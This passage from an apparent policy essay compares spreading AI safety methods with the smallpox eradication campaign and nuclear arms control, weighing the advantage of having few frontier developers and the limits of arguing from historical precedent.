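Even hostile governments have cooperated before. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Researchers cooperate more freely than governments. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other country, although most of their papers have no foreign authors.

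### A dozen companies instead of 31 countries

The small number of frontier developers is AI safety's clearest advantage over the smallpox campaign. If each of ten developers had an independent 80% chance of adopting a method, the chance of all ten adopting it would be about 11%. For 31 countries with the same odds, it would be about 0.1%. Members of a small group can also negotiate more easily and are more likely to notice if one of them breaks a promise.

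Changing a model is far simpler than vaccinating a country, because a company that runs its model on its own computers can update it for every user at once, without vehicles, refrigerators or teams going from house to house. Most leading developers are in the US or China, so a few governments could reach nearly all of them.

The advantage of having only a dozen companies to reach may not last. As the cost of building a capable model falls, more companies will be able to make one. Open-weight models already weaken the advantage, because the original developer's safeguards may not survive in copies of the model. The campaign might then have to reach thousands of users as well as the companies.

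### The limits of one precedent

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons raises many of the same difficulties as comparing it with smallpox. Hatz reviewed 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and people disagree much more about the danger of AI.

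Most of these objections also apply to smallpox, some more strongly. Unlike the smallpox virus, which had no commercial value and which hardly anybody wanted more of, AI is extremely valuable, so its developers need safety methods that preserve most of its benefits.

Even if AI safety closely resembled the smallpox campaign, it would be hard to draw reliable lessons from the campaign's history. Hatz cites other scholars' warnings that history cannot show what would have happened otherwise, that one case is a very small sample, and that the historical record may be biased. All three warnings apply to smallpox, since nobody knows whether it would have disappeared without the Intensified Programme, rinderpest is the only other successful eradication, and the campaign's leaders helped write its main history. Choosing smallpox also introduces bias because people remember it as a success, whereas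 someone who began with malaria would expect money, staff and a deadline to achieve much less.

Hatz argues that a precedent can be useful even when the two cases differ, because it can supply concepts, show which mistakes to avoid and make ambitious proposals seem possible. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. AI rules that would permanently favour the current leaders could fail for a similar reason. Hatz's review included only works that drew recommendations from nuclear history, however, so it was likely to find such comparisons useful.

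Smallpox eradication is a single case. It is enough to refute the idea that a good method will spread everywhere simply because it exists, but it cannot show that an agency like WHO would succeed with AI companies, which have different reasons to cooperate and much more to lose by slowing down.
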